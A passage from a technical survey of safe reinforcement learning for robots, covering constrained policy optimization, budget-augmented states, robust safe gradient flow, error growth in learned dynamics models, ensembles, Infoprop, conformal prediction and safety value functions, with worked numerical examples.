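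Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is rising. In the last column of the table, λ includes an extra 0.03 for each unsafe step over budget, or 0.03 less for each one under. This is enough to damp the oscillation. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated benchmark tasks, their method greatly reduced violations during training.

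Some violations remain even without oscillation, because λ rises only after the policy has exceeded its budget. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues note that training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Researchers are still working on the update rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and tests it only in simulation. Learning a separate multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counters this with a quadratic penalty that takes effect immediately.

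Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tried to keep every policy during training close to the budget. It uses a bound on how much expected reward and cost can differ between two similar policies. Each update changes the policy only slightly and projects it back toward the policies that should meet the constraint according to the bound. The projection takes extra computation, and simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a later comparison that Stooke and colleagues cite. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) found that methods of the CPO type kept rewards high but sacrificed safety, particularly on complex robots.

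### Putting the remaining budget into the state

All of these methods still train a policy whose only input is the robot's current state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task in which no weighted sum of rewards and costs leads to the best policy, and adds the multipliers to the state to solve this. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead adds the remaining budget, which is easier to interpret. The robot receives its ordinary reward until the budget falls below zero, after which it instead receives a fixed penalty at every step until the episode ends.

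Suppose a delivery robot is allowed at most 25 unsafe steps and must pass three groups of people. At each group it can take a detour, which adds no unsafe steps, or a shortcut. The first shortcut adds 15 unsafe steps and earns 6 extra points, the second adds 15 and earns 9, and the third adds 8 and earns 5. Taking both of the first two would exceed the limit. Taking the first and third earns 11 points, while taking the second and third earns 14, so the best policy is to skip the first shortcut.

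In another episode, someone walks up to the robot before it reaches the first group and stays too close for 15 steps, so the robot can no longer take the second shortcut.

| | Ordinary episode | Episode with the early encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at the first group | 25 | 10 |
| First group | detour, 25 left | detour, 10 left |
| Second group | shortcut, 10 left | detour, 10 left |
| Third group | shortcut, 2 left | shortcut, 2 left |
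| Extra points | 14 | 5 |

At the second group, a policy that receives only the robot's position would either exceed the budget after an early encounter or give up 9 points on ordinary days. The policy can learn to distinguish these cases in training because the value of each state now reflects the reward still achievable within the remaining budget.

Sootla and colleagues proved that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite cost stays within budget with probability one. The result assumes that such a policy exists. The delivery robot's policy would no longer have a finite cost if a second person could corner the robot after the third group, when only 2 unsafe steps remain. In practice, the penalty also has to be finite. On a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but at values of 10,000 and more,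 some runs went over budget again, probably because of numerical problems.

In a simpler pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues trained each policy with five random seeds and tested it on 100 runs per seed. Their policies stayed within budget on every run, while policies from Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. The cause was visible in the double pendulum task, where the Lagrangian method and CPO met the limit on average by favoring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Stooke and colleagues' improved multiplier made training more stable but hardly changed the final result, since it too limits only an average. In Safety Gym, where the robot's state has dozens of variables, the budget-aware policies exceeded the budget on a few runs, and their average task performance was lower.

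The method adds one state variable per constraint, which can slow learning. It also does not prevent violations during training, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge.

### Robust safe gradient flow

In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) sought an algorithm that could stop at any time and still return a safe policy. Mestres and colleagues (2026) extend a robust version of the method, robust safe gradient flow, to probabilistic constraints and real robots.

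Let θ be the list of numbers that defines the policy network. V₀(θ) is the quantity to minimize, here the negative of the expected reward, and V₁(θ) is the constraint, which the policy satisfies when V₁ ≤ 0. For a limit on the probability of failure, V₁ = 0.02 means that the policy fails two percentage points too often. Ordinary training would move θ in the direction −∇V₀, which improves the reward fastest. Robust safe gradient flow instead chooses the direction ξ closest to −∇V₀ that satisfies

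αV₁ + ∇V₁ᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and then sets θ to θ + hξ, where h is the step size. The term ∇V₁ᵀξ predicts how fast the violation will change. If V₁ is negative, the policy has some room, and the update may use up part of it. If V₁ is positive, the violation must shrink. The last term limits the length of the step, because the prediction is reliable only nearby. The constants α and β set how quickly the algorithm may use up the room and how strongly it discourages long steps.

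The directions that satisfy the condition form a ball centered at −∇V₁/β, so the algorithm only has to find the point in the ball closest to −∇V₀. In an example with two policy parameters and α = β = 1, increasing either parameter improves the reward equally, so −∇V₀ = (1, 1). Increasing the first also makes violations more likely, so ∇V₁ = (1, 0).

| V₁ | Chosen direction ξ |
|---|---|
| −2 | (1, 1) |
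| 0 | (−0.11, 0.45) |
| 0.4 | (−0.60, 0.20) |

When the policy is well within the constraint, the algorithm takes the ordinary step. At the limit, it improves the reward almost entirely through the harmless second parameter. Once the policy violates the constraint, the algorithm mainly reduces the first parameter. When V₁ exceeds 0.5, no direction satisfies the condition, so the algorithm moves along −∇V₁/β to reduce the violation.

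If the algorithm knew V₁ and its gradient exactly, a policy that started safe would stay safe at every update, provided the steps were small enough. In reality it has to estimate both from trial runs, or rollouts. Mestres and colleagues prove that after t updates, with high probability,

V₁(θₜ) ≤ Πₜ V₁(θ₀) + (1 − Πₜ) c̄,

where Πₜ = (1 − αh)ᵗ for a constant step size. The influence of the starting policy fades as t grows, and what remains is at most

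c̄ = ζ + ε + (√n ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

Here ζ is the bias in the estimate of V₁, ζ′ is the bias in each component of its gradient, n is the number of policy parameters, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The sampling error ε shrinks as the number of rollouts N grows, but halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Adding rollouts does not remove the bias, which comes from the estimation method. A designer who knew c̄ could tighten the constraint by that amount and satisfy the original limit with high probability.

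### Trials on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high, limit its tilt and keep its center of pressure between the contact points of its feet. They compared their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far each update changes the policy. With the same task reward, the robot learned to walk with far fewer violations under the new method than under PPO, and reached about the same final reward. The new method also kept the robot within the height limits for squatting and crawling, which PPO did not.

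On the squatting task, the new method was safer than two other constrained methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It performed the task better than CPO and about as well as Lagrangian PPO. PPO with an ordinary penalty did about as well as the new method when the penalty had the right weight. The new method's advantage over penalized PPO is that it doesn't require searching for that weight, which differs from task to task.

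The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to reach a new hover target every five seconds among obstacles, some of which moved toward it. In simulation, PPO with safety penalties traded safety for reward, and increasing the penalties made training unstable. The new method kept violations low throughout training and achieved a similar task return. The humanoid and drone policies ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles while staying inside its arena. These hardware runs were demonstrations and did not measure how often the policies fail.

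Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation departs from the theory. They take several ordinary PPO steps, treat the resulting change as −∇V₀, and correct it only when it violates the condition on ξ. This introduces biases for which they have no tight bounds. Their experiments also did not satisfy the condition on step size.

The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters. Achieving 95% confidence over the roughly 6,000 updates would take more than 8 million rollouts per update, even if the permitted gradient error ε were as large as the bound on a single sampled component. The experiment used only 4,096 parallel simulations. With α = 0.00002 and h = 0.5, the bound guarantees only that those 6,000 updates remove about 6% of any initial violation, and it multiplies the square of the gradient error by at least 25,000. Mestres and colleagues call the guarantees loose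 compared with the safety they observed.

Two other choices shorten the horizon. Each squatting update uses segments of 24 steps, about half a second, and ignores costs after the segment ends. A violation later in the ten-second episode affects training only if a later segment includes it. Training also discounts costs with γ = 0.99, which can raise the permitted failure probability about 30-fold, as calculated earlier. The humanoid's nominal limit was 10%, so the resulting bound is about 300%, which is too high to limit the failure probability.

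### Encouraging safety without enforcing it

The main objection to all these methods is that they act on the policy only during training, so nothing stops a dangerous action afterward. Even a perfect solution to a 10% chance constraint lets the robot fail in one episode out of ten. Including a safety budget in the state comes closer to limiting each run, but only if the network has learned to stay within the budget. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) notes that no constrained method yet guarantees near-zero violations for learned walking, especially during training.

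These methods work on robots for which stricter ones are hard to build, because they need only trial runs and a cost signal, not equations of motion or a precomputed safe set. Besides the G1 policies, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) transferred a constrained walking policy from simulation to Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) used limits at each step to produce smooth motion on a real G1 across varied terrain. Constraints can also be easier to set than reward weights. *ECO* (2026), which limits a walking humanoid's energy use, reports that setting a limit in physical units took less trial and error than setting a reward weight, although handling many limits at once remained difficult.

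The algorithm is model-free in that it does not use the simulator's equations, but somebody had to build a simulator accurate enough for the policy to work on the real robot. Mestres and colleagues trained the squatting policy on about 590 million simulated steps, which would take a single real robot 137 days of continuous motion at 50 decisions a second. Violations in simulation do not damage a robot, so a guarantee of safety during training would matter most for a robot that learns on its own hardware, where collecting this much experience is impractical.

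## Predicting ahead with a learned model as its errors build up

Few real robots can supply the experience that trial-and-error learning needs. One way around this is to learn a model of the robot's dynamics from a small amount of real data and let the policy practice in the model. A learned model can also show whether an action that looks harmless now leads to a crash many steps later. Both uses need long predictions, but the usual model predicts only one step. It is a neural network f̂ that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. To look further ahead, a program feeds each output back in as the next input:

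ŝ₁ = f̂(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = f̂(ŝ₁, a₁), ŝ₃ = f̂(ŝ₂, a₂), …

Such a simulated run is a model rollout. From the second step on, the network's input already contains an error. (Models that predict camera images have the same problem.)

### How fast the error can grow

Let f be the true dynamics, for now without randomness, and let eₜ be the distance between the predicted state ŝₜ and the true state sₜ. Assume that the model's one-step error is at most ε at every state the rollout visits. Assume also that one step of the true dynamics stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor L. The error after the next step then has two parts, a new mistake of at most ε and the old error stretched by L:

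eₜ₊₁ ≤ ε + L eₜ.

The rollout starts from the true state, so e₀ = 0. After one step the bound is ε, after two it is ε + Lε, and after T steps it is

e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

When L = 1, the sum is simply Tε. For a one-step error of 1 mm, the bound comes to:

| Stretching factor L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 209 mm | 2.6 m |
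| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | just under 10 mm | just under 10 mm |

A more accurate model helps little when L is above 1. With L = 1.05, the bound reaches 1 m at step 81, and halving ε delays this only to step 95.

Feedback helps because it can lower L. For example, suppose a balancing robot's lean x grows by 5% per step without correction, so that xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + uₜ. A policy that applies u = −0.15x turns this into xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ. The last row of the table then applies instead of the first if the rollout recomputes each action from the predicted state, but L is still 1.05 if it replays a fixed list of actions.

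This works only if the policy pulls nearby states together. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, predicted the motion of a cart balancing a pole and found larger errors when they recomputed the actions, presumably because the controller was reacting to predicted states that were already wrong.

Sensors also help, because a robot that measures its state and predicts afresh at every step starts each prediction with zero error. Model predictive control (MPC) relies on this. The controller plans a sequence of actions, applies the first one, then measures and plans again. But each plan still has to reach far enough ahead. The robot that drove toward a wall made its fatal mistake about 33 decisions before the crash, so even a perfectly accurate ten-step prediction would have come too late.

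### What early experiments found

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grow in practice. Their simplest test system had three state variables and adjustable stability. They trained networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. When the system was clearly stable, the error leveled off after a short horizon. It grew much larger as the system approached instability, and for unstable systems it grew too fast to plot.

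Other factors mattered less. Extra noise made predictions worse from the start but did not make the error grow faster. Going from 3 to 81 state variables did not speed up the growth either, as long as the larger system was at least as stable. On simulated robots, no type of network was consistently best.

In most cases, the error leveled off only once the predictions were too inaccurate to be useful for control. The states of a stable system stay within a limited range, which caps the error of even a useless model. On the three-variable system, predicting zero at every step did about as well as the neural networks.

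Those experiments used networks trained on single steps. Lambert and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network to predict the state at a given future time directly from the starting state, the controller's settings and that time, which avoids the recursion. It clearly beat one-step models beyond about 50 steps. However, it needs a controller that a few numbers can describe, which rules out most neural-network policies.

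A newer approach still feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs but changes how the model is trained. Ordinary training uses only recorded states as inputs, so the network is never trained on inputs that contain its own errors. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) roll the model out for several steps during training and compare every predicted state with the recording. They also replace the usual squared-error penalty with one that grows roughly in proportion to the error, because a few very inaccurate rollouts can otherwise dominate the training. Across 18 simulated systems and data from a real unstable robot, this kind of multi-step training gave better long-range predictions than single-step training, but a designer still needs to know how large the remaining errors are.

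### Mistakes that repeat

The bound above is for the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. To estimate the probability of a large accumulated error, the designer has to know how the errors at different steps are related.

Suppose a model's predicted position has an unknown error at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and L = 1. If the error is the same at every step, the errors add up, and the standard deviation after 100 steps is 100 mm. If the error is drawn independently at each step, positive and negative errors partly cancel. The variances then add up to 100 mm² after 100 steps, so the standard deviation is 10 mm.

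Suppose the model predicts that the robot will clear a shelf by 50 mm at step 100. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the robot is more than 50 mm closer to the shelf than predicted is 31% with the constant error and about 3 in 10 million with the redrawn error.

A heavy load, a worn wheel or a weak brake produces the constant kind of error, because it affects every step alike. Yet many methods have treated this error as fresh noise at each step. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics*, identified this substitution in several control methods and showed how it can fail. In their example, a variable x changes at the rate (θ + k)x, where θ is fixed but unknown and k is the controller's gain. They set k so that θ + k has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In about 16% of cases θ + k is then positive, so x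 grows without limit. When random noise replaces the fixed unknown, the same controller appears stable. A stability proof for the noisy version therefore does not carry over to the real system. However, Lew and colleagues conjecture that over long horizons the fixed unknown may be easier for a standard controller to handle than the noise.

The same issue arises with Gaussian processes, which express uncertainty about the dynamics directly by assigning probabilities to whole functions. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) showed that standard prediction methods treat the function's values at successive steps as independent, although they come from the same function. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also call the independence assumption in earlier work incorrect.

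Stability reduces but does not eliminate the difference between the effects of a constant model error and one that is redrawn independently at every step. In one of Hewing and colleagues' examples, xₜ₊₁ = 0.95xₜ + θ plus noise. If θ has a standard deviation of 1 mm and never changes, its long-run contribution to x has a standard deviation of 20 mm. If θ is redrawn independently at every step, that standard deviation is 3.2 mm.

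The remedies take more computation. Hewing and colleagues' exact method samples a trajectory one step at a time and makes each new step consistent with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the cube of the horizon. A second method, which takes less computation, draws one approximate function at the start and uses it for the whole trajectory. A third keeps the correlations in an approximate formula, and its computation grows with the square of the horizon. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) covers later versions of all three.

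### Ensembles of networks

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets and cope badly with sudden changes such as a foot hitting the ground. For robots with many joints, researchers therefore often use a *probabilistic ensemble*. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) popularized the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained five neural networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, whose variance represents aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement between the networks, which tends to be larger where data are scarce, is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

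To predict a trajectory, Chua and colleagues simulate 20 copies of the robot, called particles. At each step, one of the networks predicts a distribution over each particle's next state, and the program draws the next state from it. This method is called *trajectory sampling*. In one version, each particle gets a randomly chosen network at every step, and in the other it keeps the same network for the whole trajectory.

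On a simulated running task, the resulting planner, PETS, needed an eighth as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading model-free method. Its performance depended more on the choice of model than on how the particles moved. But PETS replanned at every step, which limits the damage from errors in long-range predictions.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version, which redraws the network at every step, overstates the system's randomness. This seems to contradict Hewing and colleagues' argument, which implies that redrawing understates the uncertainty.

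Both are right, as an example shows. A robot is supposed to stand still but jitters by 1 mm (one standard deviation) per step. Five networks all predict the jitter correctly. They also predict an average drift per step of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 mm respectively, and the true drift is zero. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the position is:

| | Spread after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Real robot, over many runs | 10 mm |
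| Rollouts that redraw the network at every step | 12 mm |
| Rollouts that keep one network throughout | 71 mm |

Redrawing the network gives more spread than the real robot's motion has, because it adds the networks' disagreement to the jitter. But if the true drift is 1 mm per step, as one of the networks predicts, the robot ends up about 100 mm away. That distance is more than eight standard deviations out in the redrawn rollouts, but well within the range of the rollouts that keep one network.

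The right amount of spread depends on what the rollouts are for. A policy trained in the model needs data that resemble the real robot's, so extra spread is a flaw. A designer checking whether the robot could hit something has to allow for every drift consistent with the data. Keeping the same network for each particle's whole rollout also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The spread among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the spread between the networks' averages is epistemic.

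### Policies that profit from the model's mistakes

When a policy trains in the learned model, it no longer runs into the model's errors only by chance. Training searches for whatever scores well, so it tends to find the places where the model errs in the policy's favor. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. Suppose the robot that drives toward a wall has only ever driven slowly, and its model wrongly predicts that it can stop from 4 m/s within 1 m, when the true distance is 4 m. If training rewards speed, the policy will learn to approach the wall at 4 m/s, because in the model this earns more reward and never causes a crash.

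Write J for the policy's expected reward on the real robot and Ĵ for its expected reward in the model. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe model exploitation through the bound

J ≥ Ĵ − C.

The policy may do worse in reality than in the model, but by no more than C. The size of C is proportional to

Σₜ γᵗ (m₀ + m₁ + … + mₜ),

where t runs from 0 to the horizon T. Each m is the largest mismatch between the true dynamics and the model in the region where the rollouts take place. The measure of mismatch is the total variation distance, the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any outcome. The inner sum appears because a mistake at one step affects all later ones. If the mismatch is the same everywhere and γ = 0.99, extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 makes C about 44 times larger.

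Costs need a similar bound, because a policy can also exploit a model that predicts too few violations. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) derives such a bound for changes to a policy. Its allowance for model error grows from zero as the new policy departs from the old. The exact bound requires the worst mismatch over all states, which nobody can compute, so the algorithm uses the average disagreement within an ensemble of models instead. In simulated walking tasks, it satisfied the constraints about as well as methods without a model and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But using the average loses the guarantee, because the average can be low even when the model is badly wrong in a few states.

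There are two ways to keep C small. One is to keep rollouts short, but a policy that practices in ten-step fragments can't learn directly from a crash 33 steps away. The other is to use the model only where it is accurate. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposed the second, and it leads to the *certain set*:

E = {(s, a) : u(s, a) < λ₁}.

Here u is the epistemic uncertainty, measured by how much the ensemble's networks disagree, and λ₁ is a chosen threshold. A rollout ends as soon as it leaves E. In the wall example, rollouts at 4 m/s would stop at once if the networks disagreed about braking at that speed, so the policy could not collect the imaginary reward.

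The certain set is reliable only if that last condition holds. Five networks trained on nearly the same data can agree and all be wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) assume that the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics, so that errors come mainly from a lack of data.

### Infoprop

Small errors still add up inside E, even when uncertain regions are left out. To address this, Infoprop (Frauenknecht et al., 2025) removes the networks' disagreement from the simulated motion and tracks it separately. Here is one step for a single state variable, with the jittering robot at position 0.

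1. **Fuse the predictions.** Network i predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance Vᵢ. The fused variance V̄ is the harmonic mean of the Vᵢ, and the fused mean μ̄ is an average of the μᵢ that gives more weight to networks with a smaller variance. In the example, μ̄ = 0 and V̄ = 1 mm². Five independent measurements would justify a variance five times smaller, but the networks share most of their data, so the fusion does not shrink it.
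2. **Measure the disagreement.** The epistemic variance D is the average squared distance between the networks' means and μ̄. Here D = 0.5 mm².
3. **Draw a sample.** As in trajectory sampling, the program picks a network at random and draws a next position from its prediction. Suppose the result is x = 1.5 mm. This number mixes jitter with the chosen network's error.
4. **Estimate the real state behind the sample.** The share of the variance that comes from the real system is K = V̄/(V̄ + D) = 2/3. The estimate therefore has mean μ̄ + K(x − μ̄) = 1 mm and variance (1 − K)V̄ = 0.33 mm². The program draws the next state of the rollout from this distribution.
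5. **Record the information lost.** If the networks agreed perfectly, K would be 1 and the estimate would have no variance. The more they disagree, the less the sample reveals about the real state. Infoprop measures this loss as the entropy of the estimate and adds it to a running total.

Averaged over many samples, the next state has a variance of exactly V̄. In the example, the spread after 100 steps is 10 mm, as it is for the real robot, instead of 12 mm.

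The rollout stops when the loss at a single step exceeds λ₁, which means the rollout has left the certain set, or when the running total exceeds a second threshold, λ₂. Frauenknecht and colleagues set both thresholds from the model's predictions on the recorded real data, separately for each state variable. λ₁ is the 99th percentile of the one-step losses, and λ₂ is 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout can therefore last about 100 steps if every prediction is as certain as the best 1%, and fewer otherwise.

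On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution. One earlier method used 11 steps, and another used at most 10. Policies trained on Infoprop's rollouts matched or outperformed those from the earlier methods on several tasks. However, learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid. On a four-legged "ant", the rollouts became shorter during training, probably because the model had overfitted its earliest data.

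For safety, the method's main assumption matters more than these results. Infoprop assumes that the fused prediction is right on average inside the certain set, so it removes the disagreement from the simulated motion. If the real robot drifts by 1 mm per step, Infoprop's rollouts still stay centered on zero, with a spread of 10 mm. Only the stopping rules could limit this error. Because their thresholds are relative to the model's own predictions on past data, a model that is uncertain everywhere also gets looser thresholds. Eisele and colleagues nevertheless build their safety filter on these rollouts, so the robot's safety depends partly on the stopping rules.

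### Eleven minutes on a real robot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, tried Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that balances with a reaction wheel. The robot is hard to predict because small differences in motor torque quickly lead to different motions, and turning depends on how the wheel grips the floor. It can stand up from any position, so it can start each new attempt by itself (*The Mini Wheelbot*, 2025).

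The robot had to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible. It drove with its current policy and sent the recordings to a computing cluster. The cluster trained the ensemble on all the data so far, trained the policy in many parallel rollouts, and sent the new policy back to the robot. The method used no physics simulator. Since the robot can only estimate its state from its sensors, the networks received a short history of estimates and motor commands instead of a single state.

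After five minutes of real driving the robot could take corners, and after six it completed its first lap. Its performance peaked after 11 minutes.

| | Model predictive controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The learned policy completed more than three times as many laps. It also learned to take fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way, which would have been hard to reproduce in a physics simulator.

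The comparison somewhat favors the learned policy. The baseline was a neural network that approximates a model predictive controller, and a person steered it with a joystick. Nobody had designed a controller for racing on this robot before. The baseline also supplied the first minute of training data. The result comes from a single training run.

This work is strong evidence that a learned model can replace a simulator on a difficult robot, but weaker evidence about safety. Training penalized crashes and leaving the track but did not prevent either. This was acceptable only because the robot is small and rugged.

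### Checking the error margins

An ensemble's uncertainty estimates can be wrong, so a designer needs some way to check them against real errors. *Conformal prediction* does this without assuming anything about the model. The designer runs the model on n recorded examples that it was not trained on and sorts the absolute errors by size. To allow a miss rate of α, the designer takes the error at rank

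r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. If it is 4 mm, the interval is the model's prediction plus or minus 4 mm, and the next true value falls inside it with a probability of at least 95%. A poor model gets a wide interval, but the guarantee holds all the same.

The method assumes that the new example is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the examples was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors. A learning robot easily violates this assumption, because its policy changes and takes it to new states, and its model changes with every retraining.

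*Adaptive conformal prediction* corrects the interval as the robot goes along. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use it for this reason. After each step, it updates the miss rate used to compute the interval:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + δ(α − eₖ),

where α is the target, δ is a small step size, and eₖ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and δ = 0.02, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.019, which widens the interval. A hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows the interval slightly. Nineteen hits therefore cancel one miss, and over a long run the share of misses settles near 5%, whatever the data. This requires an infinitely wide interval whenever αₖ falls below zero, and a robot can do little with such an interval except stop or fall back on another controller.

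The update controls only the average miss rate over the long run, so the misses can still fall at the worst moments, such as the start of every hard stop. Zhou and colleagues apply the interval to a safety condition on the next state, and their guarantee covers one step at a time. They tested the method on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor.

Covering a whole horizon takes more data and wider intervals than covering a single step. Suppose a designer wants all 100 predicted states of a rollout to lie within their intervals with 95% probability. By Boole's inequality, a miss rate of 0.05% at each step is enough. But the rank r must not exceed n, so this miss rate requires at least 1,999 examples for each step. Errors within one run are related, so each run supplies only one example per step, and the designer needs 1,999 recorded runs. For normally distributed errors, the intervals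 grow from 1.96 to 3.48 standard deviations on either side.

Another option needs fewer runs because it gives each recorded run a single score. The designer divides the error at each step by a typical error for that step, taken from separate data, and uses the largest result as the run's score. One interval for this score covers all 100 steps together, and 19 runs are enough for 95% coverage. With so few runs, though, the worst one alone determines the margin. The new run must also be exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the policy has to stay the same.

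When the main uncertainty is a fixed unknown, such as the mass of a load, splitting the risk between steps makes the safety margins larger than necessary. Lew and colleagues (2020) instead compute a set of parameter values that contains the true one with high probability throughout the task, and plan motions that are safe for every value in the set. For example, if a constant error per step has a standard deviation of 1 mm, it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 mm with a probability of 95%. The margin at step 100 is then 196 mm, and the earlier steps add no risk because an error in this range stays within the margin at every step. Splitting the 5% over 100 steps would raise the margin at step 100 to 348 mm. The method requires a stronger assumption than conformal prediction does, namely that some value in the model's range of parameters describes the real robot.

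## Learning a value function that warns of future violations

Simulating 100 steps ahead before every decision takes computation, and the safety margins widen as the horizon grows. A controller usually only needs to predict whether a violation is coming and perhaps how bad it will be, not the full sequence of states. A *safety value function*, also called a safety critic, estimates this directly by mapping the current state to one number that summarizes future violations. It learns to look ahead during training, so the running robot only has to evaluate a network.

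The network can learn from single recorded steps, because the future from one state consists of what happens now plus the future from the next state. For each step from s to s′, the training program computes a target from k(s) and the network's value for s′, then moves the value for s toward that target. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and most algorithms also use it to learn to predict rewards.

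### Three summaries of the same future

To compare the main designs, we replace the wall in the braking example with a painted line that the robot can cross but must not. A violation then has a depth, k(s) = −d, which is the distance past the line. The robot starts at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² until it stops, and then stands still. It makes 50 decisions a second, and γ = 0.99.

The *feasibility value function* of Günster and colleagues adds up all future violations, discounted:

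V(s) = max(k(s), 0) + γE[V(s′)].

The *constraint decay function*, which Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use as one of their examples, depends only on when the first violation happens. Let c(s) be 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Then

F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))γF(s′).

This gives F = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is 1 in a state that already violates the constraint and 0 if no violation ever occurs.

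*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, an older method from control theory, keeps the worst value of k that the robot will ever reach:

H(s) = max{k(s), H(s′)}.

A positive H is how far the robot will cross the line, and a negative H is how much room it will have left. Unfortunately, this equation has too many solutions. If k never exceeds 5 m, a network that returns 5 m for every state satisfies it perfectly. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discounted form:

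H(s) = (1 − γ)k(s) + γ max{k(s), H(s′)}.

Each update now shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ, so the equation has only one solution. That solution approaches the true worst value as γ approaches 1. The equation above evaluates a given policy. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the robust version, in which the robot takes its best action while a disturbance works against it.

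Here are the values for three starting distances from the line:

| | 0.8 m | 0.95 m | 1.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total violation, V | 14.0 m | 3.2 m | 0 |
| Discounted time to first violation, F | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Worst k, without discounting | 0.20 m | 0.05 m | −0.10 m |
| Worst k, discounted form of H | 0.05 m | −0.10 m | −0.25 m |

Starting 0.8 m from the line, the robot crosses it at step 28 and stops 0.2 m past it. The undiscounted worst k is the stopping margin d − v²/2b with its sign reversed, so a network that learned it would recover from data the margin derived algebraically for the wall.

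V and F are zero for exactly the same states, those from which the policy never violates the constraint. F is nearly the same for a 20 cm overshoot as for a 5 cm one, because it doesn't include anything after the first violation. V includes both depth and duration, and about 12 of its 14.0 m come from the time after the robot has stopped beyond the line. Unlike F and H, V is therefore lower if the policy backs out again, which gives training an incentive to produce that behavior. For the same reason, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) minimizes a discounted sum of costs in states where a violation is already unavoidable. But a short, deep violation and a long, shallow one can have the same V.

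### Discounting, and outputs that never reach zero

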